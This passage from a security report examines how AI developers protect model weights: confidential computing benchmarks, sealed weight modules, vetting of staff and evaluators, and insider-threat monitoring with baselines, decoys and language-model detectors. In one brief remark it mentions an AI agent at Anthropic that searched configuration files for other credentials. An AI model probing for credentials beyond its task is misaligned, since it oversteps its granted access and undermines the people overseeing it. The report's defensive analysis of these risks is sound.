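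Finally, everyone relies on the chip makers. If someone stole a manufacturer's signing keys, or found a way to read an enclave's memory, the signed statements would prove little. *Security Model*, the AI company Cohere's documentation for its encrypted service, lists leaks through hardware timing and attacks on the chip itself among the remaining risks.

These measures protect a finished model. Training usually happens outside an enclave, so unencrypted weights exist before the design takes effect. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either securing the training machines as well as possible and destroying the unencrypted copies afterwards, or training the model in an enclave too. With enclave training, even the developer's own staff would never have direct access to the weights.

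### Cost and readiness in 2026

Recent measurements have weakened the long-standing objection that confidential computing is too slow. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models with confidential mode on and off, using the same server with eight NVIDIA B200 AI chips. When answering requests, a well-configured system lost about 1–3% of its throughput, while standard software without adjustments lost 30–40%. Training lost 10–13%.

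The calculations run at nearly full speed, and the delays come from encrypting communication. Each instruction to the chip takes about 12 microseconds longer to submit, which adds up when software sends instructions one at a time. In a synthetic test, this made each step 2.4 times slower, and bundling the instructions reduced the slowdown to 4%. The delay from encrypting traffic between chips is harder to avoid and accounts for all of the slowdown in training.

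Asad and Grunseid work for a company that sells confidential AI, so they have an interest in reporting a small loss. But their method is careful, and they report bad results alongside good ones. They didn't test whether the protection works, or measure systems spread over several servers, which they expect to be harder. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested an older chip and found a fairly stable loss of throughput, though a larger model reached its capacity with fewer simultaneous requests than without the protection. The 30–40% figure probably matters most in practice, because a company that sees that loss and doesn't know how to fix it will turn the feature off.

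Hardware protection is improving. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* reports that NVIDIA designed its 2026 system to encrypt data across the fast connections between chips, and NVIDIA advertises protection across a rack of 72 AI chips. Gaps remain against determined attackers. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, rely on an enclave in the computer's main processor to isolate their memory and verify code, and that the security guarantees of commercial products exclude physical attacks.

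The surrounding software is less mature. Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft and OpenAI, and Amazon and Anthropic, are working to bring confidential computing into production, but that a substantial gap remains between demonstrations and production systems. Companies lack a common format for attestation, and their monitoring tools don't work well inside an enclave. Outsiders have trouble checking what exists. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open system of this kind, says that Google has published neither the source code nor the finished program for its own service, and that Anthropic's paper came without a working implementation.

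As of late 2026, a developer can reasonably use confidential computing to run a model on a single server. It isn't yet dependable for training a frontier model or for keeping out someone who can open the machine.

### A sealed module for the weights

Even a good enclave depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them could expose the weights. Gekker and colleagues propose replacing most of them with a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that stores the weights and does all the calculation inside. The device takes in requests and returns answers, but it has no operating system or general-purpose commands, so no one can instruct it to release the weights.

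In one possible design, the weights sit in memory that the device can write only once, separate from the memory for requests and answers. Fixed connections let the calculation use the weights but give the weights no route to the output. A second circuit watches for invalid operations, and sensors could erase the contents if someone tries to open the case. Banks already use simpler sealed devices for encryption keys. Building one that holds a full AI chip is much harder. But because the device does only one job, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that parts of it are secure, which is probably impossible for an ordinary processor.

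The complete module is not yet for sale, and Gekker and colleagues think it is several years from production. They cite estimates of 18 months to four years for the casing alone, if it is to withstand attacks by the most capable states. They suggest aiming for a slowdown of less than 10%.

A module would suit a finished model better than one under development. Researchers often need to change the weights or study them directly, and a device that keeps them hidden would make that harder. Developers would probably have to keep working copies elsewhere, which would be easier targets for a thief.

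Someone can also use a model's answers to imitate it through distillation, which means training a second model on those answers until it behaves similarly. To counter this, the module would need to limit the detail in each answer or watch for suspicious patterns of requests, and Gekker and colleagues describe this as an open problem. Distillation requires a lot of access and may produce a weaker model, so forcing a thief to rely on it would still be a considerable improvement.

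### Staff at cloud and data-centre companies

Anthropic's models run in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The people who run those buildings don't work for Anthropic but are closer to the machines than most of its employees. In late 2025 a critic argued on an online forum that this arrangement probably put Anthropic in breach of its own security policy.

Anthropic's policy at the time promised strong protection against "corporate espionage teams" and made no exception for teams at cloud companies. The critic argued that Anthropic couldn't keep this promise. If a senior executive at one of those companies ordered a theft, the critic said, the team would have practically unlimited access to the machines, and a competent team could then extract the weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* recommended measures that weren't standard practice, which the critic took as a sign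 that ordinary data centres lacked the necessary protections. The critic put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year at only about 6%.

In the comments, one Anthropic employee wrote that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions for its partners. Another replied that the policy excluded sophisticated insiders and so didn't cover the scenario, because people with authorised access at a partner company are insiders in the usual sense.

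The critic objected that hardly anyone would read "insider" to include another company's executives. The second employee then clarified that by "insider" they had meant people authorised to access the weights, and that the promise still covered people who could only reach the machines. The employee had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against such people, but didn't know all the details. Another commenter argued that competent cloud companies design their systems so that no operator can read a customer's data, even while standing next to the server.

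The policy's wording supports the critic's case better. In the version that Anthropic reprinted in its ASL-3 report, the footnote about sophisticated insiders is attached to the words "internal employees", and corporate espionage teams appear separately in the list of attackers the policy covers. The footnote's definition refers to anyone with access to "systems that process model weights", which could describe a data-centre technician, but only if read out of context.

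It is harder to tell whether a theft would succeed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention that an outside firm verified Amazon's restrictions on its own operators, which suggests that an employee couldn't simply log in. Anthropic also requires its hosting partners to have protections against insiders, keep audit logs and test their defences. But their paper lists physical access among the remaining dangers for enclaves, and chip makers don't promise protection against it. A team with an executive's support could also be harder to catch than one dishonest technician, because the executive may control the people who would investigate.

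A breach is therefore plausible but unproven, and Anthropic has security reasons not to publish the details that would confirm it or rule it out. It could still safely clarify whether its promises cover a cloud company's technicians and executives. Confidential computing should help most against cloud staff, provided their employer doesn't control the key-management service.

### What a researcher can remember

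Every measure so far depends on the weights being large or encrypted, so none would stop someone from leaking a research idea they had memorised. Even if the idea were written down as two kilobytes of code, it would pass through a limit of 10 megabits per second in under two milliseconds. Encrypting it doesn't help, because the researcher has to understand the idea to work on it.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers only weights, and the company handles its other intellectual property under a broader security programme. Thiergart and colleagues count research and software that would help a rival build a comparable model as assets in their own right. Their building requirements depend on whether a company wants to prevent the theft of only weights and keys or of algorithms as well. The distinction is useful because the two goals can conflict. Researchers work faster when they share ideas freely,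 and this doesn't make the weights less secure if they use the model through a restricted interface.

To protect ideas, a company has to limit who learns them, as OpenAI did when it confined certain projects to approved staff. It can divide a project so that few people know all of it, but each employee still needs to know enough to do their job, and they take that knowledge with them when they leave.

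## Who should be cleared to work with the most sensitive systems?

A developer can't make researchers forget its ideas, so it has to be careful about whom it tells. It must be just as careful in choosing the people who approve requests for weights, control the key-management service or write the code inside an enclave. Software can limit what each of them can do alone, but the developer still has to decide whether to give them the job.

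### What a background check covers

Most technology companies rely on commercial background checks, which according to Gekker and colleagues typically cover only criminal records and past employment. These checks won't show that an applicant owes money to a criminal gang or meets regularly with a foreign intelligence officer.

A records check may not even show who someone is. North Korean operatives have obtained IT jobs at American companies with stolen identities and AI-generated images. Some ran "laptop farms", collections of company laptops inside the United States that they controlled from abroad. A stolen identity passes the check because the records belong to a real person with a clean past. Companies could cheaply address this without a clearance system by meeting new staff in person and comparing them with their documents.

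A government clearance investigation goes much further, covering the applicant's finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment, past jobs and social media. The applicant fills in long forms, gives fingerprints and may have to take a polygraph test. Lying on the forms can bring criminal penalties, whereas a private employer can usually only fire the person. Most of the questions are about leverage, because large secret debts make someone easier to bribe and a hidden affair or addiction makes them easier to blackmail.

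RAND's guide to American government vetting separates three decisions: whether someone is fit for government employment, whether they can hold a position of public trust, and whether they can have a security clearance or hold a sensitive position. AI developers' model weights are extremely valuable but mostly not classified, so a public-trust check, which the government uses for responsible jobs that involve no classified information, may suit many of their staff better than a full clearance.

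### Before and after trust

*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) divides personnel security measures by whether they come before or after an organisation gives someone access. Martin used to head the British government's authority on protective security. "Pre-trust" measures include checking identity, criminal records and work history, and sometimes looking for financial or psychological weaknesses. "In-trust" measures include monitoring, support for staff in difficulty, and confidential channels for colleagues to raise concerns. Both kinds depend on governance and culture, which Martin and Mercer call "foundations". Employees won't use a reporting channel, for example, if they think the company will punish them for it.

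A background check can do little by itself, because most known insiders became active only after they joined. Martin and Mercer, who report this finding, also say that deliberate infiltration is less common. This is probably true, but the known cases may make infiltration look rarer than it is, since an infiltrator trained by a foreign state is harder to catch than an employee with a grudge. Martin and Mercer themselves warn that the best insiders may never be found.

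Martin and Mercer's paper is mainly about AI systems, and they try to adapt the vetting of people to these systems. A company could read a system's model card, the developer's summary of its purpose and test results, as a kind of CV, and a public body could keep a record of the system's past misbehaviour. Instead of checking for debts and suspicious contacts, Martin and Mercer suggest looking at the data the system was trained on.

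### Five levels for AI staff

The most detailed scheme for AI companies is in the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, published by the SL5 Task Force. This non-profit was founded in March 2025, and its technical group has about 100 members from AI companies, government and data-centre firms. The acknowledgements include the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic, though this doesn't mean that they endorse the draft. Version 0.1, from March 2026, is labelled a preliminary draft, and no developer has to follow it. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

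The standard assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to its access to protected models and critical infrastructure. Each level adds obligations to those of the level before it.

| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | Duties and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Disclosure form; repeat every 18 months | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Baseline company access; standard confidentiality agreement |
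| SenL-2 | Disclosure form | As for SenL-1 | As for SenL-1, for a more sensitive job |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Closer than SenL-2 | Report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Form, plus interviews with the person and their references | Closer than SenL-3 | Give notice of travel; accept two-person approval |
| SenL-5 | As for SenL-4; repeat every 13 months | Intensive, covering each use of the most restricted systems | Custody of weights; unescorted entry to secure areas; restrictions after leaving |

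The disclosure form is a "Private SF-86", modelled on the questionnaire that the American government uses for clearances. The company can check the answers only against sources that the law lets a private employer use. Everyone fills it in, including people at SenL-1, which is a lot to ask of staff, such as those in marketing, who will never work with a model.

The interval between screenings is surprisingly similar at SenL-5 and SenL-1. If someone turns against the company at a random moment, the next screening is on average six and a half months away at SenL-5 and nine months away at SenL-1, while a theft takes only hours or days. Repeat screening may find a debt or a suspicious pattern of travel before it leads to anything, but once someone has decided to steal, the company has to rely on other controls.

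The rules for secure areas are a larger problem. Only people at SenL-5, the top level, may enter a "Red Zone" without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. But any system with network access to protected models or research must be inside a Red Zone, including the systems researchers use every day. A developer that followed the draft literally would have to clear much of its research staff to SenL-5 or escort them all day. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a later wording of the screening rule, concentrates on people with unescorted access to the smaller enclosures that hold the weights, who are a much more practical group to vet intensively.

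Thiergart and colleagues don't claim that the scheme would stop a major intelligence service. They call private vetting "inherently limited" and ask whether it can ever be enough for SL5. Partly for this reason, they require two people to authorise any operation on the weights, at least one of whom must be a SenL-5 custodian. Under the later wording, a company can either use the five levels without the government or enter a formal partnership in which the government investigates staff and decides who passes. The task force thinks the partnership would give the strongest assurance, though it might need new legislation.

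### Adapting government clearances

Gekker and colleagues argue for government help with vetting. The government could extend its existing security clearances to AI researchers in sensitive roles, or it could run a narrower investigation without issuing a clearance, such as checking an applicant for links to foreign intelligence. Only the government can do this check properly, because the relevant files are secret.

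Clearances would also let intelligence agencies share more with AI developers. An agency that learns of a plan to recruit a developer's engineers can share the details only with people cleared to receive them. Gekker and colleagues want the government to help AI companies obtain facility clearances, which allow a company to do classified work, and to train security officers to manage those clearances. They also want agencies to release unclassified warnings about how foreign states approach AI staff, which would help companies that have no cleared employees.

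They list background checks tenth among their most cost-effective priorities. Background checks ranked eleventh by score but moved up because the list leaves out a higher-scoring item that also appeared among the most important priorities. Background checks didn't make the top ten for importance, scoring 24.20 on a scale from −10 to 100. The highest-scoring priority, a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage, got 46.89.

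These scores come from a workshop of 14 people, and the scale exaggerates enthusiasm. A participant's top mark counts as 100 and the next as 10, so in a group of ten, two top marks would supply 20 of the 24 points. Participants also disagreed more about background checks than about the average project. The study calculated cost-effectiveness by dividing importance by the effort required and by the number of existing projects plus one. Background checks scored 0.48 and confidential computing 0.02, even though participants rated confidential computing as much more important. The ranking therefore suggests that better vetting is a neglected improvement that takes fairly little effort, but not that developers should do it before protecting the weights themselves.

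### Lessons from pathogens and nuclear material

American laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens and toxins already screen staff under the Federal Select Agent Program. The FBI checks each person against criminal, immigration and security databases. The law bars several groups, including anyone convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, users of illegal drugs, and most foreign nationals from countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism. Approval lasts at most three years.

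A fixed list is quick to apply and leaves little room for prejudice, but it catches only what is already on record. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's own biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Some of his colleagues dispute this, and he died before any trial. If the FBI was right, the attacker was an expert with years of authorised access. Since 2012, laboratories with the most dangerous agents have also had to make their own assessment of each person's suitability, both before granting access and for as long as the person has it. They must also have staff report concerns about themselves and their colleagues.

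Nuclear programmes focus more on monitoring people after they are hired. The Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program covers people who work with nuclear weapons or with large amounts of material that could be used to make them. They need a high-level clearance, and then supervisors, medical staff and security reviewers reassess them every year. A supervisor who doubts someone's reliability must take them off these duties at once. The programme screens for illness, exhaustion and drinking as well as disloyalty. People who lose their certification can ask for a hearing. Civilian nuclear plants require psychological assessments, and the number of random drug and alcohol tests they carry out each year must equal at least half the number of staff covered.

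An AI developer could screen researchers with something like the pathogen check and use something like the nuclear programme for the few people with custody of weights, but both would need changes. China isn't on the list of terrorism sponsors, so the pathogen rules wouldn't exclude its citizens, although Chinese espionage is one of the main worries of American AI companies. The nuclear programme's random drug tests make sense for reactor operators, but they have little to do with whether an engineer will sell the weights.

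The number of people these programmes refuse or remove would be a poor measure of their success. Most people with a drug problem or an old conviction never intended to steal a pathogen, and nobody can count the people who did intend to but were deterred from applying.

### Outside evaluators

Developers also give access to people they don't employ, such as independent evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities, often before release. Some tests need more access than a chat window provides. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses three levels of access. At AL1, an evaluator can only send requests and read the answers. AL2 adds partial access to the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, or permission to train it further. AL3 gives full access to the weights, the training data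 and the developer's documentation.

Their report, published by the British defence think tank RUSI with support from Google, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of risk. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access. The table shows some of the ratings, with a dash where Hurel and colleagues gave none.

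| Access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending requests | Medium | – | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | – | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Servers that run the model | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

Permission to change a model is the most dangerous kind of access overall. The "high" rating for sending requests is more surprising, but every paying customer of a public model can also try to get around its safeguards, so vetting an evaluator adds little there. Vetting is more useful when the evaluator gets an unreleased model or a version without its safety filters.

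Hurel and colleagues list screening evaluators' staff as one of their measures against theft, and suggest that access could depend on a person's clearance or on the scope of the test. Most of their other measures would limit the damage if screening failed, such as credentials that expire automatically and environments from which no one can export data. They call the ratings indicative and expect them to change as evidence accumulates.

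The leak of Meta's LLaMA model in 2023 supports combining user approval with restrictions on use. Meta had approved the researchers who received the model but hadn't restricted what they could do with the files, and the weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

Screening also creates a conflict of interest when developers do it themselves, because evaluators are supposed to find faults in their systems. A developer can reject a critic on security grounds without having to explain itself. Developers that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise independent evaluators "sufficient access", but Hurel and colleagues note that the term has no agreed meaning. It would be better for a neutral body to screen evaluators once and for every developer to accept the result. This would also save small research groups the cost of a different process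 at each company.

### Objections and replies

American AI developers employ many researchers from abroad, but the United States generally gives clearances only to its own citizens. If developers required clearances for all research staff, they would lose some of their best people. This could harm security too, because those people would take what they know to their next employer, possibly in another country.

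The usual reply is to reserve the strictest vetting for a small number of jobs. That works well for protecting model weights but much less so for research ideas, which far more people need to know. A narrower investigation without a citizenship rule would help, but it is hard to check the past of someone who grew up abroad, especially if that country's government might falsify the records. Thiergart and colleagues list the screening of non-citizens and of staff in foreign offices as an open question.

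Even a scheme open to every nationality could discriminate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that clearance investigators ask about finances, sexual preferences and drug habits, and that some of these requirements might be discriminatory if a private company imposed them without a government mandate. American civil rights law, for example, forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, except in jobs with a national security requirement under a statute or presidential order. A mandate would therefore protect the company from lawsuits, but it wouldn't help the rejected applicant. Questions about mental health treatment may also discourage employees from getting help, which would make them more of a risk. A company can reduce these harms by asking only about things that could plausibly lead to theft or coercion, and by letting applicants respond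 before it rejects them.

Clearance investigations can also take months. During that time a new researcher can't do the work they were hired for, and some candidates will accept another offer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts that security of this kind, including rules such as advance approval for trips to foreign conferences, will severely affect recruitment, retention and the speed of research. Thiergart and colleagues would allow provisional access during vetting if the company adds other controls, such as an escort. A developer can also start vetting early, since it won't have enough time if it waits until a model is dangerous. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* already says that developers will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research.

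The benefit may also be smaller than it looks. Suppose a developer screens 1,000 applicants, of whom one plans to steal from it and three others will turn against it years later. If the check has a 50% chance of catching the would-be thief and wrongly rejects 5% of everyone else, it will turn away about 50 people who mean no harm. Even a check that caught every planned theft would let in the three who turn later. The check could still be worthwhile, because Martin and Mercer think insiders working for a capable foreign state can do the most harm. But it becomes dangerous if managers assume that cleared staff need less supervision. Martin and Mercer call the evidence on insider risk "flimsy" and say that practitioners still struggle to find reliable warning signs, so a clearance should never replace two-person approval or the monitoring of staff after hiring.

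Government clearances would also give officials power over private research. A researcher whose career could end if the government withdrew their clearance may hesitate to criticise government policy or report misconduct. A law course on Open Casebook describes how the American executive branch has recently used revocations to punish lawyers, civil servants and political appointees. Recent court decisions suggest that judges may intervene when a revocation is retaliation for lawful activity or speech. But the Supreme Court held in 1988 that nobody has a right to a clearance, and courts have usually been reluctant to question clearance decisions.

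A developer can avoid most of this by making the final decision itself and asking the government only for information, as in the version of the SL5 scheme that companies run themselves. An agency could still harm a researcher with a vague warning that the company is afraid to ignore. The researcher should therefore get written reasons wherever secrecy allows, and be able to appeal to someone outside both the company and the agency.

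## How well does continuous monitoring catch misuse by staff?

A background check can't catch employees who turn against the company later, so a developer also needs continuous monitoring. In simulated companies, monitoring catches familiar kinds of misuse fairly well, but there is much less evidence from real companies.

### From an event to a response

If an engineer who maintains model weights starts copying them to an unfamiliar server at two in the morning, the company's machines record the login, the files the engineer reads and the data leaving the network. To make tampering detectable, software stores a cryptographic fingerprint of each log entry in the next one, so an altered entry no longer matches its fingerprint. An administrator who controls the whole log could still recalculate the fingerprints, so the company sends the latest one every few minutes to a machine the administrator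 can't reach. A rewritten log won't match that copy.

Fingerprints can't reveal an event that nobody recorded, such as the filter results missing from Anthropic's contractor platforms. A regular "still recording" signal from each machine would at least show when a machine had stopped recording.

The first delay comes from collecting the records. Some systems forward them within seconds, but others send them in batches. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber monitors the AI agents its staff use. A program gathers records from each computer once an hour. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could send out 450 gigabytes between collections.

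Software then compares each event with rules for actions that are nearly always wrong. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated 26 kinds of attack on a fictional company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. They include emergency access when there is no emergency, and a second approver who approves a request within seconds. Checking an event against simple rules takes about a microsecond, so it adds almost no delay, but it only detects behaviour that someone has written a rule for.

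Software can detect activity nobody anticipated by learning a baseline of each user's normal working hours, machines and amounts of data, then flagging departures from it. The copying at two in the morning stands out if the engineer works days, but not if their job is to move models at night. Many detectors compare whole days, so they may raise an alert only after the day is over. A new employee has no history to compare with. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) points out that normal behaviour also shifts over time, so analysts have to keep adjusting the baselines, and that a detector trained on one company's staff rarely works at another.

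The signals feed into an anomaly score, usually one per person. In Canale's design, a rule that fires constantly adds little to the score, and the score halves every six hours unless something new happens. Waiting for a second signal takes time, and making the score decay more slowly causes more false alarms, which rose from about 10 a day to 120 when Canale lengthened the half-life from 1 hour to 24. Someone who takes a small piece each week could therefore stay below the alarm threshold.

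A person then reads the alert and decides whether it is serious, a step called triage. This probably takes most of the time, especially if the alert arrives at night and joins a queue. The company can save time by letting software suspend access before triage. *RedChronos* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu that can cut an employee off from the internal network before security staff look at the case.

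In Canale's simulation, software acting on a language model's verdicts contained 17 attacks, after a median of 8.9 minutes. When a person reviewed every alert, the company contained 32 attacks, but the median rose to 28.7 minutes. A thief sending data out at 1 gigabit per second could take about 67 gigabytes in 8.9 minutes and 215 in 28.7 minutes. Under a cap of 10 megabits per second, those amounts fall to less than 1 gigabyte and just over 2. Limiting the rate of outgoing data therefore reduces the loss much more than containing the attack twenty minutes sooner.

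In the simulation, the software took 16 automatic actions a day, two of which affected legitimate work. The simulated company has 200 staff and faces dozens of attacks a day. Attacks are rare at a real company, so most suspensions there would probably affect innocent people. It makes sense to let software pause a large transfer of model weights, which delays an honest engineer by perhaps an hour, but to have a person decide whether to lock someone's whole account.

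### Decoys and data-loss prevention

A decoy is a file or password that nobody needs for their work. A company might leave a folder called "weights backup" on a shared drive and raise an alert whenever anyone opens it. Honest staff seldom open it, so a decoy can produce few false alarms without a baseline of normal behavior. If a company has 5,000 honest employees and two thieves, and one person from each group opens the folder in a given month, half of the alerts are real.

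Backup and search programs open every file, including decoys, so the company has to exempt them from the alerts, and a thief might then work through an exempt program. An engineer who knows where the real weights are has no reason to open a fake copy. Decoys are probably better at catching people who have to explore, such as a snooping colleague or an outsider with a stolen password. A fake password could also catch an AI agent like the one at Anthropic that searched configuration files for other credentials.

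There is little research on how well decoy files catch misuse by staff. The standard test for detecting insider threats is the CERT dataset, a set of simulated company logs from Carnegie Mellon University. Version r5.2 records when people open decoy files, but Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026), in *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*, left these records out because they did not consider them genuine user activity.

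Data-loss-prevention tools inspect what leaves a computer by email, upload or USB stick. They look for recognisable content, such as the format of a password or the fingerprint of a known file, and can block the transfer. Staff can evade most of these checks by encrypting or splitting a file, and all of them by photographing the screen, so the tools are better at preventing careless leaks than deliberate theft.

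Over ten months, Uber's monitoring found hundreds of passwords and keys that staff had accidentally shared outside the company's network through AI agents. Uber then added a tool that blocks such leaks as they happen, and 97.2% of the items it blocked were real credentials.

### Two malicious people among 5,000

Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, two of them malicious, and a detector that catches 90% of malicious people and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On average, the detector flags 1.8 malicious people and about 50 innocent ones (1% of 4,998), so only about 3.5% of the people it flags are malicious.

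If the detector rescores everyone each week, it produces about 2,600 false alarms a year. Investigating them at two hours each would occupy two and a half full-time analysts, who would almost never find misuse. They would probably become less attentive, as the testers did in Anthropic's study of permission prompts.

| Design | People watched | Malicious people flagged | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
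| One detector for the whole company | 5,000 | 1.8 | 50 |
| Two independent detectors that must agree | 5,000 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Two detectors that share a fifth of their false alarms | 5,000 | 1.6 | 10 |
| One detector for people with access to weights, one of them malicious | 100 | 0.9 | 1 |

Requiring a second detector to agree removes nearly all false alarms if the two are independent, but often they won't be. An employee with a deadline works late and downloads more than usual, which would set off both a detector for odd hours and one for large downloads. If a fifth of the first detector's false alarms also set off the second, as in the third row, about six in seven alerts are false. The best second signal, such as the absence of any approved job that would explain the copying, comes from a different kind of record.

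The last row depends on the assumption that one of the two malicious people has access to the weights. If malicious people were no more common among staff with access than elsewhere, the share of true alerts would stay at 3.5%. Even then, the company would get one false alarm per round instead of 50 and could investigate it properly. The company would not monitor the second malicious person, but that person can do less damage without access to the weights.

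Simulations support combining signals. Canale allowed ten false alarms a day and compared detection with and without links between accounts, devices and programs. Following the links raised the share of attacks found from 62% to 81% for attacks that crossed several systems, but made little difference for those that stayed within one. Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework*, simulated a company with eight malicious insiders. Requiring several kinds of evidence before confirming a case cut false accusations from 33.7 to 0.2 per run, but confirmation took longer.

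A detector that requires two suspicious signs before reporting someone can miss careless staff altogether. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) simulates a company in which one developer's only mistake is to put a password into shared code. Such a detector would never report this developer, so Flynt runs a separate scan for single events that are serious in themselves.

Bulk copying, the kind of theft that matters most for weights, also needs special treatment. In Canale's simulation, every method that kept false alarms to a workable number missed the large reads and transfers that appeared in only one log. Canale then added a baseline for each account, each table of data and each hour of the day, which found 29 of 39 such cases without more false alarms. Including the hour was essential, because detectors that ignored it raised alerts about nightly backups and missed 12 of the 14 unusual transfers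 between sites. Canale designed this fix after seeing the failures, so 29 of 39 is probably optimistic. The result is still a good reason to build detailed baselines for the few systems that hold weights before trying to profile the whole company.

### Why the best scores come from invented staff

Several studies report nearly perfect detection. In the system by Li, Zhu and colleagues, several language models vote on each log entry, and models that did well in earlier tests get more weight. On CERT r5.2, the system found 99.3% of malicious samples and wrongly flagged 1.9% of harmless ones, and 97.5% of its alerts were correct. The apparent conflict between these figures and the base-rate calculation comes from the test set.

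According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), CERT r5.2 has 99 insiders among 2,000 employees, a share more than a hundred times that in the worked example. Malicious acts are still rare, making up 10,306 of about 79.9 million entries in the full dataset. But Li, Zhu and colleagues followed earlier studies and kept fewer than 20,000 harmless samples. If the same error rates held across the full dataset, the system would raise about 10,200 true alerts and 1.5 million false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be correct.

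Alghamdi and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their test data. In their system, one language model rates each stretch of ten events on 17 risks, such as copying to a USB stick, and a second uses the sequence of ratings to identify malicious stretches. This worked much better than giving a single model the raw logs. But 46% of the stretches they tested were malicious, and the harmless ones came from the same 99 insiders before and after their malicious activity, so the system was never tested on an employee who was honest throughout. *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM* (2025) tested its detector on ten randomly chosen users from one version of the CERT dataset and only on the insiders from another.

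*An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested a language model on 385 synthetic log entries, of which four were malicious, a more realistic proportion. The model found all four, but as expected, most of its alerts were false. It raised 39 false alarms, so about one alert in eleven was right.

The number of false alarms also depends heavily on the choice of language model. Flynt gave ten models the records of the same simulated company. Before any insider had done anything wrong, most models flagged one of the 48 innocent employees, while Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39. In tests by Li, Zhu and colleagues, the same model flagged more than 60% of harmless samples. A company therefore has to test the model it plans to use, including on records from a period without misuse.

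Eight of Flynt's ten models also blamed a victim. In the simulation, an insider tricks a colleague named Chris over the phone, then logs in to Chris's account from an unknown device. Chris's normal sessions continue the same day, which suggests that somebody else is using the account. All ten models connected the call to the login, but only two cleared Chris. The simulation had only three insiders and the models date from early 2026, so the ranking means little now. The mistake is still worth guarding against, because a company that acted on it would suspend the person it should be helping.

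Language models can instead sort alerts from other detectors. In Canale's simulation, this removed about 90% of false alarms from the analysts' queue, but it also removed 31–44% of the attacks that earlier steps had detected, depending on the model. Canale got better results by sending the highest-risk alerts straight to people and letting the model close others only when it reported high confidence. With Google's Gemini 4, this left 61% of all attacks in the queue, with about six false alarms a day, and the model dismissed none of the detected attacks. In three new simulations, 57% of attacks stayed in the queue, and the model dismissed four detected attacks.

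### From simulated logs to real companies

CERT's simulated employees don't behave much like real ones. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Chimera*, asked five security experts to rate the realism of log entries from 1 to 5. CERT scored 1.78, partly because its emails are mostly meaningless combinations of words. Logs from a contest between student teams scored 4.25. Yu and colleagues' own simulation, in which language models play the employees, scored 4.20.

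Yu and colleagues then trained four detectors on CERT and tested them on their new simulation. Three flagged every item as malicious. The researchers have an interest in showing that CERT is inadequate, and their own dataset is also synthetic. But if detectors fail when moved from one simulated company to another, there is little reason to expect them to work at a real one.

Detectors also do worse against attacks their designers didn't anticipate. Canale's complete system found 88% of attacks of the types its rules were written for, and 17% of the others. A thief at a frontier developer may well do something no rule covers, so the lower figure could be more realistic. Detection is also harder in a larger company. When Canale made the company and its traffic ten times larger, the share of attacks that one system found within a limit of ten false alarms a day fell from 62% to 32%.

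The detectors did poorly on real logs. Canale tested them on 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, during which a team of authorised testers had broken in. Even with 100 false alarms a day, the detectors noticed the testers only once. Flagging every unusual combination of user and machine would have produced 32,000 signals a day, because honest people constantly log in to machines they haven't used before. This test was unusually hard, since the detectors had only one kind of record and no list of who owned which device. A developer with better records should do better, though nobody has published a test showing by how much.

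Xiaohongshu says its monitoring system cut the number of log samples its security staff must analyse by about 90%, but this figure doesn't measure how many insiders the system caught or missed. At Uber, 34% of alerts about AI agents were real, 17% were correct but harmless and 49% were false. The same system had raised no false alarms on a benchmark of 260 harmless tasks. The two results are compatible because the true error rate could still be about 1%, which would produce many false alarms across the more than 10,000 sessions Uber's system handles each day.

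Analysts can cope with half of alerts being false, since they can check each one. But none of these companies knows how many insiders it missed. Planting simulated thefts in the real logs would give at least a rough estimate.

### What monitoring costs the staff

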